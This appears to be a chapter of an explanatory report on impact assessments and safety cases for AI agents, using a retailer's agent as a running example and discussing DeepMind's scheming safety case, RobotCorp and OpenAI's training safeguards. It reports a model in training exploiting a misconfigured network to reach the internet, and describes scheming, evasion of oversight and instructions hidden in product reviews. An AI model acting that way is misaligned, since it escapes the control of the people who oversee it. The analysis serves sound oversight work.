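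The instructions also tell assessors to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. A department that hasn't found out whether people can recover from a wrong decision would therefore score it as reversible. American environmental law instead requires at least a short study when a proposal's significance is unknown, unless an exclusion covers it. The revised questionnaire partly fixes the scoring problem by allowing "unsure" as an answer to a few questions, such as whether the training data are biased, and requiring the assessor to explain the uncertainty.

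### The four levels and their duties

A department's duties depend on the system's impact level. The table is based on the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which defines each level partly by how permanent the effects tend to be. The Deputy Head is the senior official in charge of a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

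| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Typical reversibility | Reversible | Likely reversible | Can be difficult to reverse | Irreversible |
| Typical duration | Brief | Short-term | Ongoing | Perpetual |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
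| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy Head | Treasury Board |

Training requirements also increase with the level. Staff who use a Level I system need no training under this text, while those who use a Level IV system need recurring courses and a check that they completed them. One assessment the Government of Canada published for a Level I project lists no training, no continuity plan and no approval.

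The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the aims included more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed giving clients notice even at Level I and requiring the Assistant Deputy Minister responsible for the program to approve systems at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, a person would still make the final decision, and the Deputy Head and the Treasury Board would still give approval.

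The draft also added the system's context and the sensitivity of its data to the definitions of the levels, which still include reversibility and duration. The tool's page of May 2026 lists the same factors. The additions make the levels more complete but harder to apply, because a system can have brief effects and very sensitive data, and the definitions give no rule for combining the factors.

### The retailer's agent

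Some of the three actions fit these definitions better than others. Action A, the $80 refund, clearly belongs at Level I because a mistake would cost little and staff could correct it quickly.

The impact level of Action C, the deletion, depends on the backup. If someone notices a mistake the next morning, the retailer can restore most of the records, so the effects are likely reversible and short-term, as at Level II. If nobody notices until newer backups have replaced the good copy, the loss is irreversible. The assessor can't choose a level without knowing how quickly staff discover wrong deletions.

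The email in Action B shows why defining levels by severity and permanence together is a problem. Nobody can take back the addresses it discloses, so its effects are irreversible and perpetual, as at Level IV, but for most recipients they are also minor, as at Level I. They could be fatal for the customer hiding from a violent partner, so the assessor should grade the email by the person at greatest risk, as HSE does for individual risk.

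A level applies to a whole system, but the retailer's agent performs all three actions. If the email puts the agent at Level IV, a person would have to make the final decision on every $80 refund, which is again far too much review. If the agent is at Level II because most of its work is harmless, it could send the email on its own. As with criticality, the retailer could grade each function separately if it split the agent into several agents that share no tools.

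The deletion might not count as an administrative decision, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes as one that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. A benefits office clearly makes such a decision when it refuses a claim, but if its agent deletes a claim record while cleaning up its database, the office could argue that it has only done maintenance. Losing the record may still hurt the claimant as much as a refusal. Assessors therefore need to consider everything an agent can change, even through actions that nobody would describe as decisions about people.

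### Assessments in Europe, the United States and ISO's guidance

Other assessments use different triggers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a *data protection impact assessment* for risky uses of personal data. The EU's AI Act adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment* for some uses of AI. In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets rules for federal agencies that use "high-impact AI". ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is international guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society.

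| | Who must do it | Trigger | Main contents | When to revisit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | A use likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms | Purpose, necessity and proportionality, risks, safeguards | When the risk changes |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain users of AI in credit and insurance | First use of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except critical infrastructure | How and how often people will use it, who is affected, risks, human oversight, complaints | When these details change |
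| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Output that is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety | Purpose and benefits, data, possible impacts, costs, independent review, who accepts the risk | On a schedule set in the assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Thresholds that the organisation chooses | System, data, setting, interested parties, benefits and harms, foreseeable misuse | As part of continuing monitoring |

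Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it by amending the Act through a package known as the AI Omnibus. Parliament voted on the package on 16 June 2026, and the text is in its *Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses that Article 27 covers, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

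Only the GDPR is likely to apply to the retailer, and only if it has customers in Europe. The retailer isn't a federal agency, so the rules for agencies don't cover it. The AI Act's list includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and access to public benefits, but not a shop's refunds or mailing lists. An agent that could destroy the records of 40,000 people would therefore need no assessment under Article 27, while a bank would need one for a program that only scores loan applications. These lists identify sensitive subjects fairly well, but they weren't designed to identify powerful tools.

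The GDPR is a better fit because it regulates how personal data are handled. It treats erasing personal data as processing, and accidentally losing or disclosing them as a breach, so it covers both the email and the deletion. Article 35 gives examples of high-risk processing, such as large-scale use of health data, but doesn't say exactly what makes a risk high. Guidelines from European data protection authorities list nine warning signs, two of which are usually enough to require an impact assessment. The retailer would probably have two, because its agent processes personal data on a large scale and uses new technology.

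If the assessment finds a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must consult the regulator before it starts. A company that mitigates the risk may not have to consult the regulator, but it must still do the assessment. This avoids some of the problems with deducting points for mitigation from the initial score.

### Who fills in the form

Most of these methods rely on a description of the system's risks written by the organisation that wants to use it. One example is Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for a prototype AI assistant that would help clear a backlog of pay cases. The data modernisation team of Human Capital Management, the same group that wanted to use the assistant, completed the assessment. The result was Level II.

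It is reasonable for the people building a system to score it, since they usually know most about it. But they also do the extra work if the score is high. The retailer's 88 points put its agent at Level III, and slightly more generous answers that lowered the score by 4 points would return it to Level II. A team could honestly consider a deletion "likely reversible" because it has a backup, without having tested whether the backup works.

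Canada's main check on a department's impact assessment is peer review. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first compare the department's answers with the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. The guide treats both earlier work on the system and payment for the review as possible conflicts of interest. At Level IV, the experts must produce at least two independent reports.

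This is a serious check, but it starts at Level II, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the reviewers who would have noticed the mistake. Departments must publish the results, but outside readers can't easily tell whether the answers are true. Reviewing a random sample of Level I assessments would close most of this gap at a modest cost.

There is little evidence on the quality of completed assessments. According to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has written a guide to make answers more consistent and improve their quality. That suggests officials saw room for improvement, but it doesn't measure how bad the answers were. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that users of the process include the Royal Canadian Mounted Police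 and the employment and transport agencies, and that its designers have repeatedly re-evaluated it. Scores from different versions may therefore not be comparable. In Europe, organisations rarely publish their data protection assessments, and those they do publish are mostly final reports with little detail about how the assessors worked.

One useful test would be to have two teams assess the same system separately and compare the impact levels they assign. Another would be to compare an assessment's predictions with what happened a year later. The 2024 draft of the Canadian directive would make the second test easier, because it requires departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrode the system.

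### Whether anyone asks the people affected

Consultation counts for little in the Canadian score. It is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that earned all the other points would score 87% and receive the full deduction without consulting anyone. Some of the groups that count as consultees are internal, such as the department's own legal services and communications staff. Clients or their representatives are one option on a list of outside groups.

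The GDPR requires companies to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", but leaves the company to decide when that is. Article 27 of the AI Act requires the assessor to identify the groups likely to be affected, but does not require the assessor to speak to them. Chiara and Galli, who compare the EU's assessments for data protection, AI and large online platforms, treat stakeholder involvement, controls and publication as separate issues. This separation is useful because a company could publish an excellent report without consulting the people it covers.

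A pilot in San José, California, shows what the people affected might add to an impact assessment. The city collected images of its streets, and companies used them to train software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and vehicles that people were living in. Someone living in one of those tents would immediately ask who receives the pictures, which an engineer training the software might not consider. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* reports that the public reacted swiftly and fiercely. The research group had already been working with the city's privacy office on a process that would let community organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope.

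The retailer can't consult every customer who is hiding from someone, and some may not want to identify themselves. It could ask a domestic violence charity instead. One conversation might be enough to produce a rule that no mass email may contain a postal address, and a program can then enforce that rule on every mailing.

A reviewer of single actions would struggle to do the same. Someone with a minute to approve an email can check its recipients and wording, but probably won't think of a danger that affects one customer in thousands. Assessors also consider what happens after a mistake. If the agent deletes a customer's record, she may be unable to log in to complain, so the retailer needs a way to hear from people whose records have been deleted.

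### An assessment made before the actions

Impact assessments are harder to apply to agents than to ordinary automated systems because an agent chooses its actions after the assessment. When one of these ordinary systems decides benefit claims, the assessor knows in advance that it will grant or refuse each claim and that each decision will mainly affect one claimant.

The retailer's assessor might approve an agent that "removes duplicate customer records". The agent removes three records in March, then 40,000 in July using a new matching rule it wrote itself. The description still fits, and the retailer hasn't changed the agent's functions or tools, but the assessor may never have considered a removal of that size.

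A longer description wouldn't solve this, because nobody can list every sequence of calls. A better assessment would state limits within which its conclusions hold. For example, the retailer could assess its agent on the condition that:

- no refund reaches $100;
- no email goes to more than 50 people or contains a postal address;
- the agent deletes at most 100 records a day, and every record stays recoverable for 30 days.

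As with the daily caps on deletions, the assessor can then examine the worst result the limits allow, as long as programs outside the agent enforce them. Actions B and C would both exceed the limits, so each would need a separate decision, and the retailer would have known from the assessment which calls to stop.

These limits don't cover harmful combinations of tools, such as reading private notes and then emailing them, so the assessor also needs a hazard analysis such as STPA.

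### When to assess again

An impact assessment can be repeated as a system develops. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before it goes live, to check that the answers match what they built. They must then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The government suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many clients, operate in a fast-changing environment or are rated Level III or IV.

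An agent should be reassessed when it gets a new tool, permission, group of users, model or source of data, or when a human check is removed. The first three changes are the easiest to detect because they normally leave a record. The retailer could make its permission system block any tool that the current assessment doesn't list, so that developers can't forget the reassessment.

Full reassessment every time would be too slow. The Canadian guide suggests allowing perhaps one to three months for a peer review, and a retailer might change its agent every week. The three environmental tracks offer a way to screen the changes themselves:

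| Track | Changes to the retailer's agent |
|---|---|
| Excluded | A new greeting; a tool that reads data the agent can already see |
| Short assessment | A higher refund limit; a new email template; use by a new group of staff |
| Full assessment | A new power to delete, publish or pay; a new kind of sensitive data |

The exclusions need an exception for extraordinary circumstances. For example, a tool that reads public product reviews and changes nothing seems to belong in the first row, but it needs review if the agent using it can delete records, because anyone could hide instructions to the agent in a product review. A good screening question is therefore whether a change lets new people influence the agent, as well as whether it gives the agent new powers.

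A series of small changes can also bypass the process. If the retailer raises the refund limit by $50 every month, each increase looks minor, but after 16 months the limit has gone from $100 to $900. Screeners can prevent this by comparing each change with the settings at the last full assessment, not with the previous month's.

Some changes happen without anyone at the retailer deciding on them. The company that supplies the model may update it, or the owner of an outside tool may change what a command does. Customers may start using the support agent for something new, such as asking it to settle disputes with delivery companies. An agent with command-line access can write itself a new tool. A trigger that depends on a developer's request would miss all of these changes.

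The retailer would also have to monitor the agent's actions and any requests to exceed its limits. If the assessment assumed about 20 deletions a week and the log shows 300, someone should find out why, even if every deletion was within the daily limit. A manager might sensibly approve one large mailing as an exception, but if managers approve one every Friday, mass email has become part of the agent's normal work and the retailer needs to assess it that way.

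## Safety cases: arguing that a deployment is safe enough

An impact assessment can give the retailer limits for its agent, such as 100 deletions a day, but someone still has to show that the agent is safe enough within those limits. Engineers do this by writing a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988, and AI developers have taken an interest in it since 2024.

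### The parts of a safety case

The British Ministry of Defence expects the argument in a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". So that readers can check this, authors keep several parts separate:

- The *top claim* is the conclusion that the reader has to accept or reject.
- The *context* specifies which system the claim covers, where and how people will use it, and what the terms mean.
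- *Sub-claims* are smaller statements that together support the top claim.
- The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the sub-claims to the claim above them.
- *Evidence*, such as test results and logs, supports the lowest claims.
- *Defeaters* are recorded reasons why a claim might be false.

A defeater is a reason to doubt the safety argument, unlike a hazard, which is a state of the system. The retailer's agent can treat a father and son with the same name as one person, which is a hazard. If the retailer claims that this rarely happens, but its test data contained no such families, the gap in the data is a defeater. Other defeaters are evidence that directly contradicts a claim, such as a log of 50 wrongly deleted customers.

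Authors can answer a defeater with evidence, change the system so that the doubt no longer applies, or narrow the claim. If none of these works, they should leave the defeater in the case as an open doubt, where the decision-maker can see it. *Assurance 2.0*, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2021, sets a demanding standard. Its users look for support for each claim, search for defeaters, and judge the remaining doubts, aiming for a case in which no credible doubt could change the conclusion.

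Buhl and colleagues expected AI developers to need different arguments as their systems became more capable. A developer can argue that a weak system is unable to cause catastrophic harm (an *inability* argument). For a more dangerous system, it must argue that safeguards would prevent the harm (a *control* argument) or that the system wouldn't use its abilities to cause it (an *alignment* argument). For Action C, the retailer could argue that the agent has no tool for deleting more than 100 records a day, that a separate program restores wrongly deleted records, or that the agent reliably recognises real customers.

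The AI company Anthropic, which published sketches of safety cases for advanced models in 2024, thought a complete one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It also thought a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible, and suggested that the conclusion should ideally be an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

### Two notations

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two main notations are *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) and *Claims-Arguments-Evidence* (CAE). GSN is common in high-risk industries, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used it.

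GSN calls a claim a *goal* and a piece of evidence a *solution*. The author can place a *strategy* between them, such as "argue over each hazard in turn". GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. CAE has fewer symbols and puts an argument between each claim and whatever supports it. Assurance 2.0 uses a version of CAE in which each step also needs a *side claim* that explains why the step is legitimate. For instance, if a developer splits a claim into one sub-claim per hazard, the side claim would be that the list of hazards is complete.

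People can misuse either notation. Feakins and colleagues criticise a CAE diagram for an AI system that links the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack to evidence, with no argument between them. The retailer would make the same mistake if it drew a box containing "the agent doesn't delete real customers" above a box containing "test report". A reader couldn't tell why the tests were enough.

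### A fragment for the deletion

The table below shows part of a case for Action C, with the name of each part in both notations. The numbers are invented, as before.

| GSN | CAE | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Top claim | If the agent deletes 40,000 suspected duplicates, the retailer can expect to lose for good the records of at most two real customers |
| Context | System description | One version of the model; at most 100 deletions a day; deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days |
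| Context | Definition of harm | Hazard H-1: the database has no complete record of a real customer |
| Strategy | Argument | Estimate how many real customers the agent deletes, then subtract those whose records the retailer restores |
| Justification | Side claim | A customer's record is lost for good only if the agent deletes it and nothing restores it in time |
| Goal 1 | Sub-claim 1 | About 1 deletion in 1,000 removes a real customer |
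| Solution | Evidence | Staff checked 5,000 proposed deletions and found 5 mistakes |
| Goal 2 | Sub-claim 2 | The retailer restores at least 95% of the wrongly deleted records |
| Solution | Evidence | A program restores a deleted account when its owner tries to log in, and did so in all 1,000 trials |

The agent would wrongly delete about 40 customers, and restoring 95% of them would leave two deleted. But sub-claim 2 has a defeater: many customers don't try to log in within 30 days. The trials showed that the program works when somebody logs in, but didn't measure how often that happens.

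The retailer can check its log-in records. Suppose only 35% of customers log in during any 30-day period. Then

$$40{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.65 = 26$$

customers would lose their records for good, and the top claim is false. The retailer therefore changes the system so that deleted records stay recoverable for 400 days. To answer the defeater, it also needs evidence that nearly everyone logs in within that time. Customers in general would be the wrong group to measure, because an agent that has to choose between two similar records may well keep the more active one. Suppose the retailer looks only at customers who share a name and address with someone else, and finds that 98% of them log in within 400 days. The expected loss is then 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 customers.

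Sub-claim 1 is also somewhat uncertain, since 5 mistakes in 5,000 is a small sample. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could be as high as 2.1 in 1,000, which would mean 84 wrong deletions. The expected loss would then be 84 × 0.02 = 1.7 customers, which doesn't change the conclusion. A full case would need more branches, including one for instructions an attacker hides in a customer's name.

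The consequences of the action enter the case at three points, one of which is the hazard list. The fragment covers only H-1, so a reader could accept every line of it and still not know whether the agent loses customers' requests to opt out of marketing emails. STPA and other hazard analysis methods are meant to fill this list, and the safety case can be no more complete than their results.

The operating limits reduce what the evidence has to cover. With a cap of 100 deletions a day, staff have a chance to notice a faulty matching rule after a few hundred records. Without the cap, the rule would run on all 40,000 records before anyone saw a result, so the sample of 5,000 would have to be representative of them all.

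Changing only the standard of acceptability can reverse the conclusion. If the retailer had set its standard at $10,000 of its own losses instead of two customers, the first version of the argument would have passed, because 26 lost accounts would probably cost the company far less than that.

AI developers also use consequences to decide which hazards to consider. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A reviewer would ask similar questions about a deletion, such as how soon it would cause harm and whether it could be undone. But "severe" here means much greater harm than a retailer losing its records, so a company that buys a model can't assume the developer has considered the problems that company faces.

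### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim was that the model couldn't cause severe harm inside the company by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument had two premises. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both a high level of stealth (S) and an awareness of its own situation (A). Tests suggested that this model lacked at least one of them:

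$$\text{severe harm} \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore no severe harm}$$

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined those premises. Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four months of one person's time in total, and they had little contact with DeepMind. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its argument and some of the reasons that argument might fail.

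Their most important finding for review by consequence was that DeepMind hadn't provided an analysis of criticality. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the evidence is strong enough. The reviewers therefore made their own assessment using the three factors from the car industry's standard:

- Severity was high, because the case was about severe harm.
- Exposure depended on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment". It could be high if the claim covered all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome.
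- Controllability was uncertain, because someone or something might get around the company's oversight.

The reviewers concluded that the combination pointed towards high criticality. The unclear scope makes a large difference. In the car industry's grid, the highest scores on all three scales give level D, but a narrow trial that lowered exposure from E4 to E2 would give level B. This is only an analogy, because exposure in a car means how often the driver meets a dangerous situation, while the reviewers used it to mean how widely Google might use the model. A useful criticality analysis for agents would need its own definition of exposure, such as the number and importance of the systems the agent can change.

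Severity was also hard to assess because DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm". The reviewers chose a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also found that the case didn't specify whether "the model" included its tools and memory.

The reviewers then looked for severe accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both companies had ordinary controls, and in each case a single accepted change caused the accident.

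Knight's loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so only CrowdStrike is a counterexample under their definition. A defender of DeepMind's case could reply that both incidents were accidents, while the case was about deliberate harm. But the reviewers' point about permissions still applies. If one ordinary mistake by someone with the right access can cause $2 billion of damage, an agent with the same access may not need exceptional ability to do similar damage.

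It isn't clear whether DeepMind used the safety case in its decision to deploy the model or wrote it as research. If it was research, the missing criticality analysis is a much smaller fault, but the case also shouldn't reassure anyone about the deployment.

### RobotCorp, and a decision not to deploy yet

Some of the same people then tried to build on DeepMind's case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined RobotCorp, a company whose robots share a workspace with people in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants an agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. RobotCorp already has a safety case for code written by people, so the researchers considered only the new dangers from the agent scheming or making mistakes. The company required losses below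 $10 million and a very low risk of physical injury.

The team first asked whether RobotCorp could adopt DeepMind's case as a ready-made component, as a car manufacturer might use the safety documents for a braking chip. It couldn't, partly because DeepMind's argument relied on oversight inside Google, which, as Barrett and colleagues observe, a customer doesn't get when buying the model. The harm threshold was also far too high. The reviewers took "severe" to mean at least $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. For the retailer, whose thresholds treat $10,000 as Catastrophic, it would be 100,000 times too high.

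Barrett and colleagues then traced how the agent could cause harm. Bad code could reach a robot and injure a worker. The agent could damage other company systems, such as finance. It could also affect the safety case itself, for example by corrupting evidence or producing documents too complex for the decision maker to follow. An unreliable agent that deletes test results does similar damage without intending to deceive anyone.

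Comparing the case with British government guidance on human insiders revealed pathways the team had missed. The agent might influence employees, teach a malicious employee new skills, or help an outsider access company data. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers in other industries list hazards before writing the argument, which would have been a better order here too.

To address these dangers, the team expanded the system under review to include the agent's permissions, checks on the code, monitoring of other company systems, and changes to the robots that would limit the harm if bad code got through. It excluded the underlying model because RobotCorp can't provide assurance for a model it didn't build. The claim would last for three months, and if the model changed from Gemini 2.5 to a later version, the agent couldn't add code to the product until RobotCorp had validated it again.

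The team also changed which decision the safety case supports. The chief executive had asked whether to deploy the agent, but the final case supports a *gate review*, a meeting at which managers decide whether a project should continue to its next stage. RobotCorp would decide whether to pay for the new controls and gather evidence about them, and would consider deployment later.

The case doesn't claim that the agent is safe to deploy now because nobody has built and tested the controls yet. The team could argue only that the top claim would follow if its assumptions turned out to be true, the evidence proved satisfactory and someone dealt with the defeaters. The case lists 18 defeaters, of which only one no longer applies:

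| Target | Number | An example | Severity of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 4 | The agent may act faster than people can respond | High |
| The inability argument from DeepMind | 11 | Tools and memory may give the agent abilities that the tested model lacked | High |
| The structure of the case | 3 | Nobody has explained the target of 1 in 10,000 in the top claim | Moderate |

The team plans to remove the inability argument, which would eliminate most of its 11 defeaters. The doubts about controls are more important. One, besides the problem of speed, is that the controls are jointly sufficient only if they share no way of failing. The earlier calculations for the rule check and the reviewer show how much difference a shared weakness can make. Another structural defeater is that using the agent may change employees' behavior in ways nobody can foresee. The team rates this defeater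 as high and doubts that more evidence or a better argument could resolve it.

A gate review suits this situation, since spending money on tests does little harm if the answer is no. But the case doesn't fully support even that decision, because managers would want to compare the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do that analysis.

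The retailer could hold a similar review for Action C. Its case would support paying for a 400-day recovery system and a larger sample of deletions, while the agent continued to propose deletions without carrying them out.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

An AI system can cause harm before anyone deploys it. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. If the tasks involve tools, the model acts as an agent during training. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured network and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, dates the incident to 20 September and reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber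 Incidents* gives the date as 2 September, but it also reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after 20 September, which fits the later date better.

During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover deployment, whether inside or outside the company.

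The documents should cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors what the model does. Several of the procedures would also be useful in a safety case for a deployed agent. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes them:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
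- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The written dissent gives the job of finding defeaters to someone who doesn't depend on the run going ahead. The last rule is also valuable because it makes the approval conditional on the argument. The retailer would have to suspend all deletions if it discovered that the restoration program had stopped working, even if the agent had made no mistakes.

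In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that implementing the whole list would put the industry far ahead of its current practice, but he doesn't think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Buhl and colleagues' definition supports this main doubt, since a list of good practices is not an argument that those practices are enough. He also thinks an incident should count as soon as a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it.

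In November OpenAI described what happens after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments with no live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Tools that employees use for practical work | More reliance on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system |
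| External deployment | Customers and the public more broadly | The same, for much wider use |

Each stage extends what a mistake could affect, so the stages follow the consequences of the model's actions fairly closely. The reviewers ask whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. An internal safety group may review their conclusions, though it is not entirely clear how often. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

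IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. A safety case that relied on this control would need other evidence for actions that take effect at once, such as the two-second deletion.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that all developers be required to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set threshold of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that the thresholds would be based mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. OpenAI left open who would enforce them. Such a threshold could determine when a developer must write a safety case for a model, but not how deeply to review an agent, because the retailer's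 model has the same perplexity whether or not it has a tool for deleting customer records.

### Paperwork and the Nimrod

People who write a safety case usually want to reach a particular conclusion, so they may look for evidence that supports it, overlook evidence against it, and produce a long document that nobody has seriously questioned. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared for the Ministry of Defence. A few years later, on 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

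The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case should have identified the danger. He also found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Preparing the safety case became a matter of filling in forms. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave the impression that it had finished the job.

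The retailer could easily repeat this mistake. If its agent had cleaned the database 60 times over five years without trouble, the staff writing the case would probably regard the answer as obvious, even though that record is weak evidence about a rare failure.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety. Feakins and colleagues say that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases. They also criticise an influential proposal to have AI developers write risk cases alongside safety cases, because risk cases were meant to replace them.

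AI makes the paperwork problem worse because a language model can produce a long, consistent safety case in minutes, so the document's existence no longer shows that anyone understands the system. Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision maker write a separate statement of what they understand, what they have taken on trust and why, and which gaps matter to the decision. A colleague could test the decision maker by presenting a plausible but flawed argument, or by asking how the case would change if one piece of evidence were weaker. For the fragment on Action C, a good question would be what happens if customers start logging in less often.

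The team designed such tests for RobotCorp but didn't try them, so there is no evidence yet that they work. Writing the statements did make team members admit that they didn't understand parts of a case they had worked on.

Outside review is a more established remedy, and the DeepMind review found problems that the developer hadn't recorded. But reviewing that single published case took four months of work, and the reviewers could examine only what DeepMind chose to release. A retailer couldn't have every function of its agent reviewed this thoroughly, though it could reasonably ask an outsider to examine the deletion and leave the refunds to ordinary checks.

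Some critics think that even a well-run process harms people's judgement. Feakins and colleagues discuss the view of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This is persuasive if engineers start the case early, while they can still change the design. If they start it a week before launch, Greenblatt's criticism seems right, because by then almost everyone involved wants to launch.

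### Weak evidence about how models behave

A well-structured argument can still rest on poor evidence. DeepMind's reviewers used *confirmation theory*, which asks how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In odds form,

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\neg C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. Suppose the retailer claims that its agent can tell apart relatives who share a name and address, and initially thinks the chance of this is 50%. The agent then passes a test. If the claim is true, it would pass 95% of the time. But the test contains few such relatives, so an agent that couldn't tell them apart would still pass 80% of the time. The result raises the retailer's confidence only to about 54%. If the test contained hundreds of such families, an agent without this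 ability might pass only 5% of the time, and the same result would raise the confidence to 95%.

The evidence in DeepMind's case was closer to the weaker test. It came from simplified tasks used in place of real situations, and the reviewers found that the results only weakly confirmed the claims about the model's abilities. One of the defeaters that RobotCorp inherited is that the comparison with people was noisy, and the result was reversed on two of the five tasks. The reviewers didn't find the calculated results directly useful, but they thought working through the evidence this way was valuable.

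Developers can respond by basing the argument on safeguards outside the model. RobotCorp's team did this when it relied on controls instead of on what the model couldn't do. The retailer's fragment similarly relies on the 400-day recovery period, which protects customers however badly the agent chooses. This is usually a good choice, since engineers understand backups much better than language models.

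The evidence about controls can also be weak. OpenAI's containment failed because of a misconfigured network. NDTV reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, later found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. One of RobotCorp's proposed controls has no standard precedent, so the team would have to work out from first principles how effective the control needs to be.

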